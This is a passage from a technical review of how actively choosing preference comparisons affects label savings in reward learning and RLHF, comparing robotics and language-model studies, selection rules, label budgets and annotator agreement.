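The two learning algorithms Lee and colleagues tested coped well with skipped and "equal" answers but often did poorly when labels could be wrong. This may be partly because their reward model made no allowance for random mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer at a reward gap of 6 has a chance of about 1 in 400, so a single mistake pulls hard on the fitted scores. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes the same mistake pull on the fitted gap about 23 times less. Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing, a standard way of making a model less confident in its labels,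 but it didn't help.

One study compared selection rules on a single task, a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs per rule. Choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement, or by how close a single model's prediction was to 50:50, produced better walking than choosing at random. Rules that spread the comparisons evenly over the candidates gave no improvement and took longer to compute. These results favor disagreement more than the 2017 results did, but they come from one task and show higher scores without measuring how many labels were saved.

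One result supports the theory that near ties are informative. With 2,000 comparisons and the annotator who could answer "equal", the two uncertainty rules received more "equal" answers than the other rules, yet produced better robots. However, those answers were unusually useful because each one reliably showed that the gap was small, which a single ordinary label on a near tie can't do.

### Sixty labels and five ways to estimate uncertainty

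Information gain needs many plausible reward models to compare, which are easy to produce with a few weights but take much more computation with a neural network. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) try to reduce that computation. They train a small network briefly on eight labels, record how its weights move, and extract 200 main directions from those movements. From then on, they track uncertainty only along those directions. After each new label, a formula updates the estimate and its uncertainty without retraining on the earlier labels. Drawing a hundred plausible reward models then takes very little computation.

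They compared this method with four others on twelve tasks from D4RL, which contains recorded movements of simulated robots and hands, as well as paths through mazes. In each run, the method could choose 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000 pairs. The simulated annotator followed the Bradley-Terry model and gave the wrong answer roughly 5% to 15% of the time, depending on the task. They scored each method by how well its reward model predicted held-out labels, averaged over the whole run and rescaled.

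| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Lead of active over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | A normal distribution around the fitted weights | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | Random draws of the final layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace inference | A normal distribution along 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
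| Dropout | Randomly switched-off units | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The p-value is the chance of a lead at least this large if selection made no difference. Active selection clearly helped three of the five methods, but not Zhou and Biyik's own. They conclude that their method performs about as well with active selection as with random selection.

Their method was still the strongest or joint strongest overall. Active subspace inference beat the active ensemble by 0.05, so subspace inference with random selection must have beaten the active ensemble by about 0.04. Changing the model therefore improved results more than choosing the questions did, even though active selection gave the ensemble a large gain. A team that tested only the ensemble would see that gain and might never find out that a better model with random questions would have done more.

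The results also varied with the task and the selection rule. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement or with closeness to 50:50, active selection no longer beat random selection for either of the two best methods. With disagreement, active subspace inference did especially badly on two tasks, one using recordings of a person twirling a pen and the other a large maze.

These gains look small next to Mussmann and Liang's formula, which predicts 1.7- to 10-fold savings when 5% to 15% of labels are wrong. But the formula describes the limit of very many labels, and 60 labels is a small number for a network with thousands of weights.

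Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated labels with crowd-sourced human ones on the same twelve tasks. None of the five methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with active selection than with random selection. They suspect that the labels mix the preferences of many people, while each method assumes a single set of preferences. That is plausible, since a selection rule can waste questions on comparisons where people disagree, mistaking their disagreement for uncertainty that more answers would reduce. But they didn't repeat the test with one person's labels. Individual annotators may also have been inconsistent, or have judged the clips by something missing from the reward model's inputs.

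### Noise that increased the saving

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) study how to tune wearable robots, such as exoskeletons, using human comparisons. These are slow to collect because a person has to walk with a new setting while sensors measure the effects, and then say whether it was better than the previous one. Park and Collins allow two minutes per comparison. Their algorithm has to learn how the settings affect the person and which effects the person cares about. So far they have tested it only on simulated users.

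The selection rule, Boundary Lookahead, predicts the measurements each candidate setting would produce, then calculates how much each of the two possible answers would reduce uncertainty about a set of other close comparisons. It picks the setting with the largest expected reduction. The usual information-gain rule measures only how much the candidate comparison itself would reveal.

| Selection rule | Comparisons to reach 10% error | Label saving | Hours of testing |
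|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 1 | 32 |
| Information gain | 563 | 1.7 | 19 |
| Boundary Lookahead | 413 | 2.3 | 14 |

Nearly all the comparisons were needed for pairs with similar rewards, because the test set was designed to contain as many small reward gaps as large ones. On test pairs with a gap of at least 0.08 on a 0-to-1 reward scale, Boundary Lookahead needed only about 50 comparisons. Its relative advantage was also largest on the small gaps, so the saving should be smaller in a project where those gaps matter less.

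Adding noise to the simulation increased the number of comparisons every rule needed, but it also increased the relative saving. The larger saving is surprising because, in theory, a fixed error rate should leave the saving about the same, and growing disagreement should shrink it. Park and Collins's explanation is that information gain separates uncertainty that a label can remove from noise that it can't. Several of the simulation's assumptions also differ from the theory's.

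The simulated user rarely made mistakes except on near ties. It gave the wrong answer 24% of the time when the gap between two settings was 0.02, 7.9% at 0.04, and 0.23% at 0.08. If the gaps between randomly chosen settings were spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, about 2% of labels on random pairs would be wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case where people disagree on a large share of comparisons.

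The selection rules also received the simulated user's exact noise level, so they could avoid comparisons where the answer was likely to be close to random. Random selection kept including these comparisons. A real project would have to estimate the noise from human labels, which it is trying to use fewer of.

Apart from the noise in the labels, the simulated device reproduced each setting with an error of about 2% of the range, and the sensors had an error of about 5%. The theory assumes that the features of both options are known exactly, so it doesn't cover a rule that uses some of its comparisons to learn what the settings do.

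Finally, the largest theoretical savings come from an ideal algorithm aiming for a very small error. At a target error of 10%, a practical rule may be far from ideal even without noise, so its advantage over random selection could still grow when noise makes random selection worse.

### Conditions behind the larger savings

Having few features helps, but how few are needed depends on the selection rule. In Park and Collins's simulations, information gain saved comparisons when there were few outcomes, lost its advantage as the number grew, and needed more comparisons than random selection at the highest number tested. They suggest that with many outcomes there are large regions without data, where plausible reward models make different predictions only because they extrapolate differently. A rule that selects comparisons where predictions differ will keep choosing from those regions. Boundary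 Lookahead kept its advantage across the range, perhaps because it values a comparison by the uncertainty it would resolve elsewhere.

The reward model also has to be able to represent what the person wants. When Park and Collins fitted a weighted sum to users whose preferences were curved, the error levelled off above 10%, and even well-chosen comparisons could not bring it down to the target. Leaving out an outcome that the user cared about raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant outcomes raised it only modestly, so a team that is unsure about a feature should usually keep it if there is a reasonable case for it. Hand-made features are efficient but risky, because someone has to think of the right ones before asking the first question.

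Consistency matters because these rules all treat a surprising answer as information about a single set of preferences. The clear gains in the 2026 studies came from simulated annotators with one fixed reward function, and they disappeared when Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd. An exoskeleton with one wearer is much closer to the simulated case than a chatbot with millions of users is.

The advantage of being free to construct comparisons is clearest in the driving experiments, where questions computed from scratch worked better than questions picked from a list. Park and Collins's algorithm could likewise try any setting the device allowed. Christiano and colleagues' algorithm could only choose among clips of what the robot had already done, and early in training those clips mostly show the robot falling over in similar ways. No study varied all these conditions together, so their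 relative importance is unknown.

A problem with few features needs few labels even when they are chosen at random, so choosing them well may save little time. For five features and an excess log loss of 0.01, the rule of thumb for random selection gives 250 labels. A threefold saving would avoid 167 of them. If each label takes four seconds, as with Christiano and colleagues' clips, that saves 11 minutes, which is less time than it takes to program the selection rule. If each label takes two minutes of walking, it saves the wearer more than five and a half hours.

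## What tests with language models found

Tests of active selection with language models have found savings ranging from none to at least sixfold. One rule, double Thompson sampling, performed best in one study and worse than random selection in another. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the teams trained, which responses they could compare and how they estimated reward gaps.

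### Results from 2022 to 2024

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported an early negative result in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). Using a dataset of people's choices between summaries, they selected the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most. This did no better than selecting pairs at random. The ensemble's disagreement was only weakly correlated with its errors, so it was a poor guide to which labels would help. They suspected that the models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

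Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, argued that choosing pairs only by uncertainty works poorly because it tends to pick many that are nearly the same. They added a term that favours prompts unlike those already labelled. On two existing datasets of human preferences between summaries, their rule needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection, which means random selection needed 1.5 to 3.1 times as many.

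Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simulated annotator built on Gemini Pro. Their baseline drew pairs of responses without using the reward model. Double Thompson sampling, which compares two responses that could each be the best, reached the same win rates with far fewer labels. They kept the language model fixed and used the reward model only to pick the best of the language model's 100 responses to each prompt.

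Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested active selection with DPO in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Their rule picks the prompts to which the model's responses vary most, then picks the response pairs for those prompts with the largest reward gap according to the model itself. GPT-4 supplied the labels, and small models trained this way had higher win rates than models trained on the same number of random pairs. Two studies from 2026 tested similar rules and got worse results.

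### A rerun with newer models

Oh and colleagues ran the larger of those two tests, using a rule closely related to Muldrew and colleagues'. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, first on example answers and then with DPO on each model's own fresh responses, with three random seeds per setting. The prompts came from two public datasets and covered three tasks: giving harmless answers, giving helpful answers and following general instructions.

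Each run took its labels from one of six judges. Three were reward models: a small, weak one built on DeBERTa, the safety model Beaver 7B, and the strong general model Skywork 8B. The others were the nano, mini and standard versions of GPT-5. The same judge that supplied the labels then compared the trained model with its pre-DPO version, and the score was the trained model's win rate.

The results cover 27 combinations of task, model and judge. The table shows in how many of these each kind of selection had the higher average win rate.

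| Judge | Combinations | Random selection ahead | Active selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver 7B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork 8B | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Many of these leads are too small to be meaningful with three seeds. The results with the GPT-5 judges are clearer. For Qwen2.5-7B, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7% with standard GPT-5 as the judge, and active selection reached 49.0%. The figures were 58.1% and 51.6% with GPT-5 mini, and 53.4% and 49.1% with GPT-5 nano. A model compared with itself scores 50%, so according to standard GPT-5 and nano, a full budget of actively chosen labels left the model no better than before. Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of labelling and training.

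Active selection did look steadier for one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Oh and colleagues also gave each trained model standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, to check whether it had lost other abilities. When Gemma-2B learned harmlessness from Beaver's labels, its accuracy on these tests fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection and hardly changed under active selection. But results varied widely between seeds, and two nearly unharmed runs plus one that lost about 28 points would produce this average and spread.

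Active selection didn't reliably prevent such collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. One of those three again involved Gemma-2B, this time on general instructions with Skywork as the judge.

The collapses also show that a win rate can mislead. In one run with Beaver's labels, Gemma-2B wrote ever shorter responses until all sixteen that the researchers sampled were empty, yet Beaver still gave it a win rate above 70%. A Llama model trained on DeBERTa's labels, when asked what naphthalene does, replied that an election had not been rigged. If a selection rule had reached Gemma's win rate with half the labels, the usual formula would give a saving of 2, even though the resulting model would be useless.

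The limits Oh and colleagues name include testing only one selection rule, two datasets and models of up to seven billion parameters. They compare win rates at a single label count, so their results don't show how many labels the rule saves. With the GPT-5 judges, the rule must have needed more labels than random selection to reach the same win rate, since random selection was ahead when both used the same number.

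### Large gaps and DPO

Testing several rules for picking pairs on the same responses gives better evidence of how much the choice of rule matters. Melikidze and colleagues tested nine rules, each of which could choose from the responses of thirty language models with between half a billion and 671 billion parameters. The researchers then used the chosen pairs either for DPO or to train a reward model, starting in both cases from Tulu 3 8B, a language model already trained on example answers.

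Their score for DPO is the average gain on four benchmarks. These test school-level mathematics, following exact instructions, avoiding common falsehoods, and answering open-ended prompts, with a language model judging the open-ended answers. Their score for reward models is the gain on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model ranks good answers above bad ones. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

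The table covers eight of the nine methods. The gap is the average difference in score between the two responses in a pair, on the judge's 1-to-5 scale. MaxMinLCB, an existing dueling-bandit rule, looks for the response with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the response against which that chance is lowest.

| Method | Average gap | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
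|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin (best against worst) | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (no labels) | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Random selection | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

With DPO, the three standard dueling-bandit rules at the bottom of the table all did worse than random selection. Two of them, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, did find good responses, as they are designed to do. Their preferred responses averaged about 4.86, compared with 4.52 for random selection. But their rejected responses averaged 4.58 and 4.68, so the pairs contained little that the model should learn to avoid.

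InfoMax had a different problem. It selects pairs whose outcome is hard to predict, and the least predictable responses came from small, older models that are sometimes good and often bad. The preferred responses in its pairs averaged only 3.67, barely above the 3.56 average for rejected responses under random selection.

The two rules that select for large gaps did far better. DPO produced better models with 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The rules also ranked in the same order on three other sets of prompts, where random selection gained 0.033 to 0.052, DeltaUCB gained 0.095 to 0.114, and no dueling-bandit rule gained more than 0.020. The open-ended benchmark inflates these averages because its scores change much more than those of the other benchmarks. Without it, double reverse Thompson sampling still gained 0.083 on the original prompts, compared with 0.036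 for random selection.

Beyond a certain point, a larger gap seems to add nothing. Averaged over five seeds, the two new rules, double reverse Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB, gained 0.114 and 0.101. MaxMin had the widest gaps, but its single result of 0.111 was about level with theirs. DeltaQwen gained the most, with gaps half as wide as MaxMin's.

The sixfold saving may be partly due to DPO itself. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the test with SimPO, a related method that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference copy of the model. With the full dataset, random selection gained 0.166, DeltaUCB 0.175 and double reverse Thompson sampling 0.181. Repeated SimPO runs had a standard deviation of 0.015, so these three results are too close to tell apart. The two active rules still reached their best scores with far fewer labels, so they probably offer a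 saving to projects with small budgets. DeltaQwen lost its advantage and gained 0.145, less than random selection.

SimPO with random pairs also gained more than DPO with the best active rule, 0.166 against 0.127. That lead comes entirely from the open-ended benchmark, and DPO with the active rule did better on the other three. A team that cares mainly about open-ended answers might therefore gain more by changing the training method than by choosing pairs more carefully.

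### Smaller gains for reward models

The same rules had different effects on reward models. InfoMax, one of the worst choices for DPO, gained 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random selection. That lead of 0.019 is just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. DeltaUCB gained 0.339, beating random selection by much more than that threshold. DeltaQwen came last by a wide margin, although its pairs had wider gaps than random pairs. It always compares the same two models, so its reward model may learn to recognise the larger one's style without learning what makes an answer good.

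The result for DeltaUCB is less reliable than it looks. Its gain as a reward model fell from 0.339 in the headline run to an average of 0.282 over five seeds. Double reverse Thompson sampling averaged 0.277, and both averages are almost the same as the figure from the single run of random selection. Chance alone is unlikely to explain DeltaUCB's fall, which is five times the standard deviation between seeds. The repeated runs may have used different settings from the headline run. The researchers had tried twelve combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one that scored best on the benchmarks, separately for DPO and for reward models. Random selection has no such settings, so it could not benefit from this tuning.

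Results on the other three sets of prompts support a real but modest advantage. DeltaUCB beat random selection on all three, by 0.023 to 0.039. Double reverse Thompson sampling won on two and lost on the third. These results fit the roughly 1.5-fold saving in labels for a reward model better than the sixfold figure for DPO.

### Recorded human labels and small budgets

Zhao and Jun tested reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between two answers from an AI assistant. Their reward model was a weighted sum of features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, and it received 50 new labels at a time. Their greedy rule picks the pair whose order is most in doubt. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward model predicted held-out human choices better when trained on pairs chosen by this rule than on pairs chosen at random or by four other active rules.

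D-optimal design, which spreads labels over different kinds of pairs, did well early and then improved slowly. The smallest-gap rule, which selects near ties, started slowly but came close to the greedy rule by the end. The theory suggests this pattern, because coverage matters most while the model's estimates are poor, and labels on near ties become more useful once those estimates are roughly right.

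In a second test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Two larger reward models then evaluated the selected responses. The greedy rule did better than all five alternatives at each of three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The advantage of recorded labels is that their noise comes from people. But each pair has only one label, collected years before the selection rule existed, so the experiment can't show whether annotators would take longer over the pairs the rule selects or skip more of them.

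Lin and colleagues tested their gradient-based rule for DPO on much smaller batches. The models were Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-7B, and the tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Public reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the finished models on 100 prompts.

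Lin and colleagues' rule produced higher average rewards than random selection across the models and tasks, though in one case all the methods ended with similar rewards. Muldrew and colleagues' rule did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues plot the rewards but do not say how many labels their rule saved. They expect smaller differences between selection rules on larger models and on very noisy data.

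In another experiment, they trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different example answers, then trained each on the same three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the highest win rate for one version produced the lowest for the other. The value of a comparison therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned, so a selection rule or a list of "informative" comparisons that works for one model may not work for another.

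### The studies side by side

The last column gives the label saving where the study allows one. Otherwise it gives the direction of the result.

| Study | Goal | Candidate pool | Source of labels | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Reward model | Recorded pairs of summaries | People (recorded) | Random pairs | No saving |
| Melo and colleagues | Reward model | Recorded pairs of summaries | People (recorded) | Random pairs | 1.5 to 3.1 |
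| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Finding the best of 100 responses | Responses from a fixed model | Simulated annotator | Pairs drawn without the reward model | Far fewer labels |
| Muldrew and colleagues | DPO | The model's own responses | GPT-4 | Random pairs | Higher win rate |
| Oh and colleagues | DPO | The model's own responses | Six model judges | Random pairs | No consistent gain, below 1 with GPT-5 judges |
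| Melikidze and colleagues | DPO | Responses from 30 models | Qwen 3 235B | Random pairs | At least 6 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward model | Responses from 30 models | Qwen 3 235B | Full dataset without active selection | About 1.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | DPO | The model's own responses | Public reward models | Random pairs | Higher reward |
| Zhao and Jun | Reward model | Recorded pairs of answers | People (recorded) | Random pairs | Higher accuracy |

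### Strong models and narrow pools

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that they need little further guidance, and random pairs supply enough of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Tulu 3 8B is larger than any model they trained, yet its gain with DPO ranged from 0.016 to 0.137 depending on the rule used to pick the pairs.

Pretraining may still reduce the effect as models grow, as Lin and colleagues expect. None of the four 2026 studies in the table trained a model with more than eight billion parameters, so they don't show whether selection would help with the much larger models that leading companies train.

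Oh and colleagues also suggest that a model's own fresh responses are so relevant that almost any pair of them is worth labelling. But selection can still help with fresh responses. Lin and colleagues found a gain from it, as did Asghari and colleagues with their information-directed algorithm.

A lack of variety in the pool explains more. Melikidze and colleagues ran double reverse Thompson sampling on four pools and measured the gain with DPO:

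| Models that wrote the responses | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.112 |
| The 5 largest and the 5 smallest | 0.090 |
| The 15 smallest | 0.073 |
| The 15 largest | 0.017 |

When the responses came from only the fifteen largest models, the rule produced a smaller gain than random selection did with responses from all thirty. Nearly all the responses from the largest models were good, so there were few large gaps in quality. Ten models that differed widely in size were enough to keep most of the gain.

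One model's responses to a prompt probably vary less than those of thirty models, so a rule that looks for large gaps would have fewer to choose from in an on-policy pool. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers didn't report results for random selection from the narrow pools, and responses from fifteen strong models are not equivalent to several responses from one model. But the smaller variation could explain why searching for large gaps worked for one team and not the other.

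### What the rule mistakes for information

Weak uncertainty estimates are a good explanation for Gleave and Irving's result, since they measured the weakness directly. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested has a more basic problem, because it doesn't estimate uncertainty about the reward at all. It picks prompts with high entropy, which are those the model could answer in many different ways. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the model can accurately predict which poems people like. The formula as printed also sums each response's log-probability over all its words, so prompts that call for long answers score higher just because of their length.

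The second half of the rule picks the largest gap in reward, as measured by the model in training. In DPO, a response's reward depends on how far its probability has moved from its value in the frozen reference copy. The two models are identical at the start of training, so every gap is zero and this half of the rule cannot distinguish between them.

Later, the gaps reflect what the model has already learned. The push that a label gives the model is proportional to the chance the model gave to the opposite label:

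$$\text{push}\;\propto\;\sigma\big(r(l)-r(w)\big)$$

where *w* is the preferred response and *l* the rejected one. If the label agrees with the model, this factor is 0.5 at a gap of 0, 0.12 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. A pair with a large gap therefore teaches the model almost nothing unless the label contradicts it. Lin and colleagues give a similar account of why Muldrew and colleagues' rule sometimes starts well and then falls behind. Early on, some of the large gaps point the wrong way and the labels correct them. Once the model orders such pairs correctly, further labels on them are mostly wasted.

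DeltaUCB avoids this because it measures the gap between two responses with a separate reward model. That gap can be large even when the language model has yet to learn the difference, and training on such a pair still produces a large update.

Melikidze and colleagues built their separate reward model from twenty small networks on top of Skywork Reward V2 Qwen3 4B, a public reward model already trained on other preference data. That public model's features could help separate good responses from bad ones before the first new label arrived. Part of the sixfold saving therefore depends on labels that others had already collected, and projects in fields without such a model would probably save less.

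Even so, good estimates are not enough to beat random selection. InfoMax and double Thompson sampling used the same kind of ensemble as DeltaUCB but did worse than random selection with DPO. Double Thompson sampling's estimates were accurate enough to find excellent responses, but DPO also needed bad ones.

### A rule for a different goal

Double Thompson sampling succeeded for Dwaracherla and colleagues because their reward model only had to pick the best of 100 responses, a task that requires labels comparing strong responses with one another. Melikidze and colleagues used the rule to collect training data for a language model and a general reward model, which both also have to learn what a bad response looks like. The near-tied pairs that the rule collected were poorly suited to that purpose, though the studies differ in other ways too.

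The goal also helps explain the size of the savings. For reward models, the formula based on annotator agreement predicts a saving by a factor of 1.25 to 2.5 when two annotators agree on 60% to 80% of comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues' figure of about 1.5 falls within that range, as does most of Melo and colleagues' range of 1.5 to 3.1. These matches are rough because the studies used different rules and measured accuracy in different ways.

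The sixfold saving for DPO is far outside the range, but it measures improvement in the responses a language model writes, while the formula describes how well a fitted model predicts labels on pairs like those in the pool. A pair whose label was never in doubt can still help a language model write better responses. DeltaQwen is the extreme case, since it assumes every label in advance.

With human labels, the sixfold saving could be smaller or larger. The judge in that study gave labels without random noise, whereas people would often disagree about close pairs. Random selection includes many more close pairs than DeltaUCB does, so noisy labels might hurt random selection more and make the saving larger. But the reward model that guides DeltaUCB would also learn from noisy labels, and people may not share the judge's view of which gaps are large. Finding out which effect is stronger would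 require human labels on pairs chosen by both methods.

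## Setting a budget for human judgments

Language-model projects have used from a few thousand to more than a million human labels. OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts used about 65,000 comparisons. Two years later, InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs but far fewer independent labels. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023.

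*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) breaks down the human comparisons collected for Anthropic's early assistant. Annotators chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In one kind of task they picked the more helpful response, and in the other they picked the more harmful one.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
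|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model's best responses, picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

The dataset contains 162,000 comparisons, but a typical conversation supplied about four, so they cover only about 40,000 conversations. When the researchers reviewed their annotators, about twenty people had produced roughly 80% of the data. The dataset leaves out every comparison where the annotator had only the weakest preference, so a team planning a dataset of the same size should expect to pay for more labels than it keeps.

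Several recent collections rely on sources other than paid annotators. LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, released about 140,000 votes in 2025. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million pairs of forum answers, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. The public Skywork reward models of the same year learned from about 26 million pairs, most labelled by AI judges. These totals reflect what each developer could get, which may be more or less than it needed.

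### What more labels have bought

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward models improve with more labels. The labels came from a six-billion-parameter reward model that simulated a human annotator. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that number, all of them improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training four times on the same labels made no difference to the final result, while using four times as many labels helped substantially.

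The 2,000-label threshold may not apply to newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 simulated labels. They used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and measured the gain in true reward over an average response. One smooth curve fits the whole range:

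$$\text{gain}\approx a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

where *M* is the number of labels and *a* and *b* are constants. Going from 100,000 labels to 200,000 adds about 90% as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, but takes ten times as many labels. The same shape held when the simulated annotator was noisy enough to reverse a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so a planner can treat each doubling within this range as adding a nearly constant amount.

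Growth is slow partly because the best response in a large collection is only slightly better than the best in a smaller one. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses. If the true rewards are independent and normally distributed, the best of these is at most about √(2 ln 2*M*) standard deviations above average. This limit is about 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, even if the labels identify the best response perfectly. Aouad and colleagues' theory assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs, so it doesn't cover active selection.

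Human labels have produced a similar curve. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula in which accuracy is about 72% at 80,000 labels and rises by 1.5 percentage points for each unit of the logarithm of the label count. Doubling the labels therefore adds about one point if the logarithm is natural, or a little under half a point if it is base 10. Gaining three points would take about 7 times as many labels (nearly 600,000) with natural logarithms, or 100 times as many with base 10.

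New prompts improve a reward model more than extra responses to old ones. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied the two separately, with up to 11,000 maths questions and 40 solutions per question. For the same amount of data, more questions produced better reward models than more solutions to each question. Their labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the finding applies to preferences only by analogy.

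In the same study, the gains that levelled off came from adding prompts to the language model's own training, after the reward model was finished. Asghari and colleagues nevertheless cite it as evidence that RLHF gains little from a large increase in preference data. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also concerns training prompts, and reports that raising the share of newly collected data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the language model worse. Neither result shows that a reward model stops benefiting from more labels.

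Reward models seem to stop getting better at predicting some preferences as data grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests, more forum pairs made the models steadily better at spotting planted flaws and made the larger ones better at recognising correct answers, but there was no trend on subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models became more neutral about style as they learned, while some of the tests' judges favoured long or elaborate answers. A developer can't correct such a mismatch by buying more labels from the wrong population.

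Free forum votes can still reduce the number of paid labels needed. Wang and colleagues trained on forum votes first and then on 7,000, 100,000 or 800,000 human preferences. The first stage helped most when the human dataset was small. The choice of forum also mattered, since training on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange gave 62.8% accuracy on human votes and training on the same number from Reddit gave 55.1%.

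### What annotator agreement says about the ceiling

People disagree about many comparisons, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict a single label. Suppose a share *p* of annotators prefers the first option in a pair, and let *u* be |2*p* − 1|. An even split gives *u* = 0 and a unanimous one gives *u* = 1. Two randomly chosen annotators agree with probability (1 + *u*²)/2, while a perfect model, which always predicts the majority's choice, is right with probability (1 + *u*)/2. Averaging over all pairs gives limits on the best possible accuracy in terms of the agreement rate *a*:

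$$a\;\le\;\text{best possible accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The lower limit applies when people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies when every pair is equally hard.

| Agreement between two annotators | Best possible accuracy on single labels |
|---|---|
| 63% | 63% to 75% |
| 73% | 73% to 84% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |
| 90% | 90% to 95% |

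Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, on a sample of about 320 comparisons. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Judging by the 63% figure, a reward model with 72% accuracy could already be close to its ceiling, but two crowdworkers may agree more often than a crowdworker and a researcher do.

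Agreement between annotators depends on how a project builds its pairs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) describes a benchmark of AI agents' work that pairs a strong attempt with a lower-ranked one and gives annotators detailed rubrics. Two people who labelled a sample reached a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.71 to 0.86. This corresponds to raw agreement of about 86% to 93% if the two options are chosen equally often. Clearer instructions can make labels more consistent, but the wide gaps in quality between the attempts also make the choices easier.

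A team can raise the highest accuracy a model can score by testing against majority votes instead of single labels. If 75% of annotators prefer the same option in each pair, a perfect model predicts 75% of single labels but 84% of three-person majority votes. The extra labels make a model's errors easier to see without improving the model.

### A second label or a new pair

For training, labeling a new pair is usually better than labeling the same pair again. Suppose again that each label matches the majority view 75% of the time. A team with 9,000 labels could put one on each of 9,000 pairs, or three on each of 3,000 pairs and train on the majority. The second plan reduces the share of wrong labels from 25% to 16%. But the information a noisy label gives about which option is better is roughly proportional to (1 − 2*q*)², where *q* is the error rate, so a majority of three gives only about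 1.9 times as much information as a single label while using three times as many labels.

Keeping all three votes as separate labels avoids this loss. For a reward model with a few fixed features, three labels on each of 3,000 varied pairs are almost as useful as one label on each of 9,000 pairs. With thousands of features, the 3,000 pairs are likely to miss some of the differences between responses that the model has to learn. Hou and colleagues' preference for new questions is consistent with this.

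Repeat labels are worth collecting in a few cases. A test set needs some, because without them the team can't tell whether errors come from a poor reward model or from disagreement among people. Repeats also help when new pairs take a long time to prepare. If an expert spends ten minutes writing a prompt and two minutes comparing the responses, six repeat labels take as long as one new pair with its label. DPO may also benefit from repeats on close pairs, since a language model can memorise a single wrong label.

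The choice of annotator matters as well. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the comparison and the annotator together. In the model with a reliability number β, which multiplies the reward gap, the information in one label about the gap is

$$\beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

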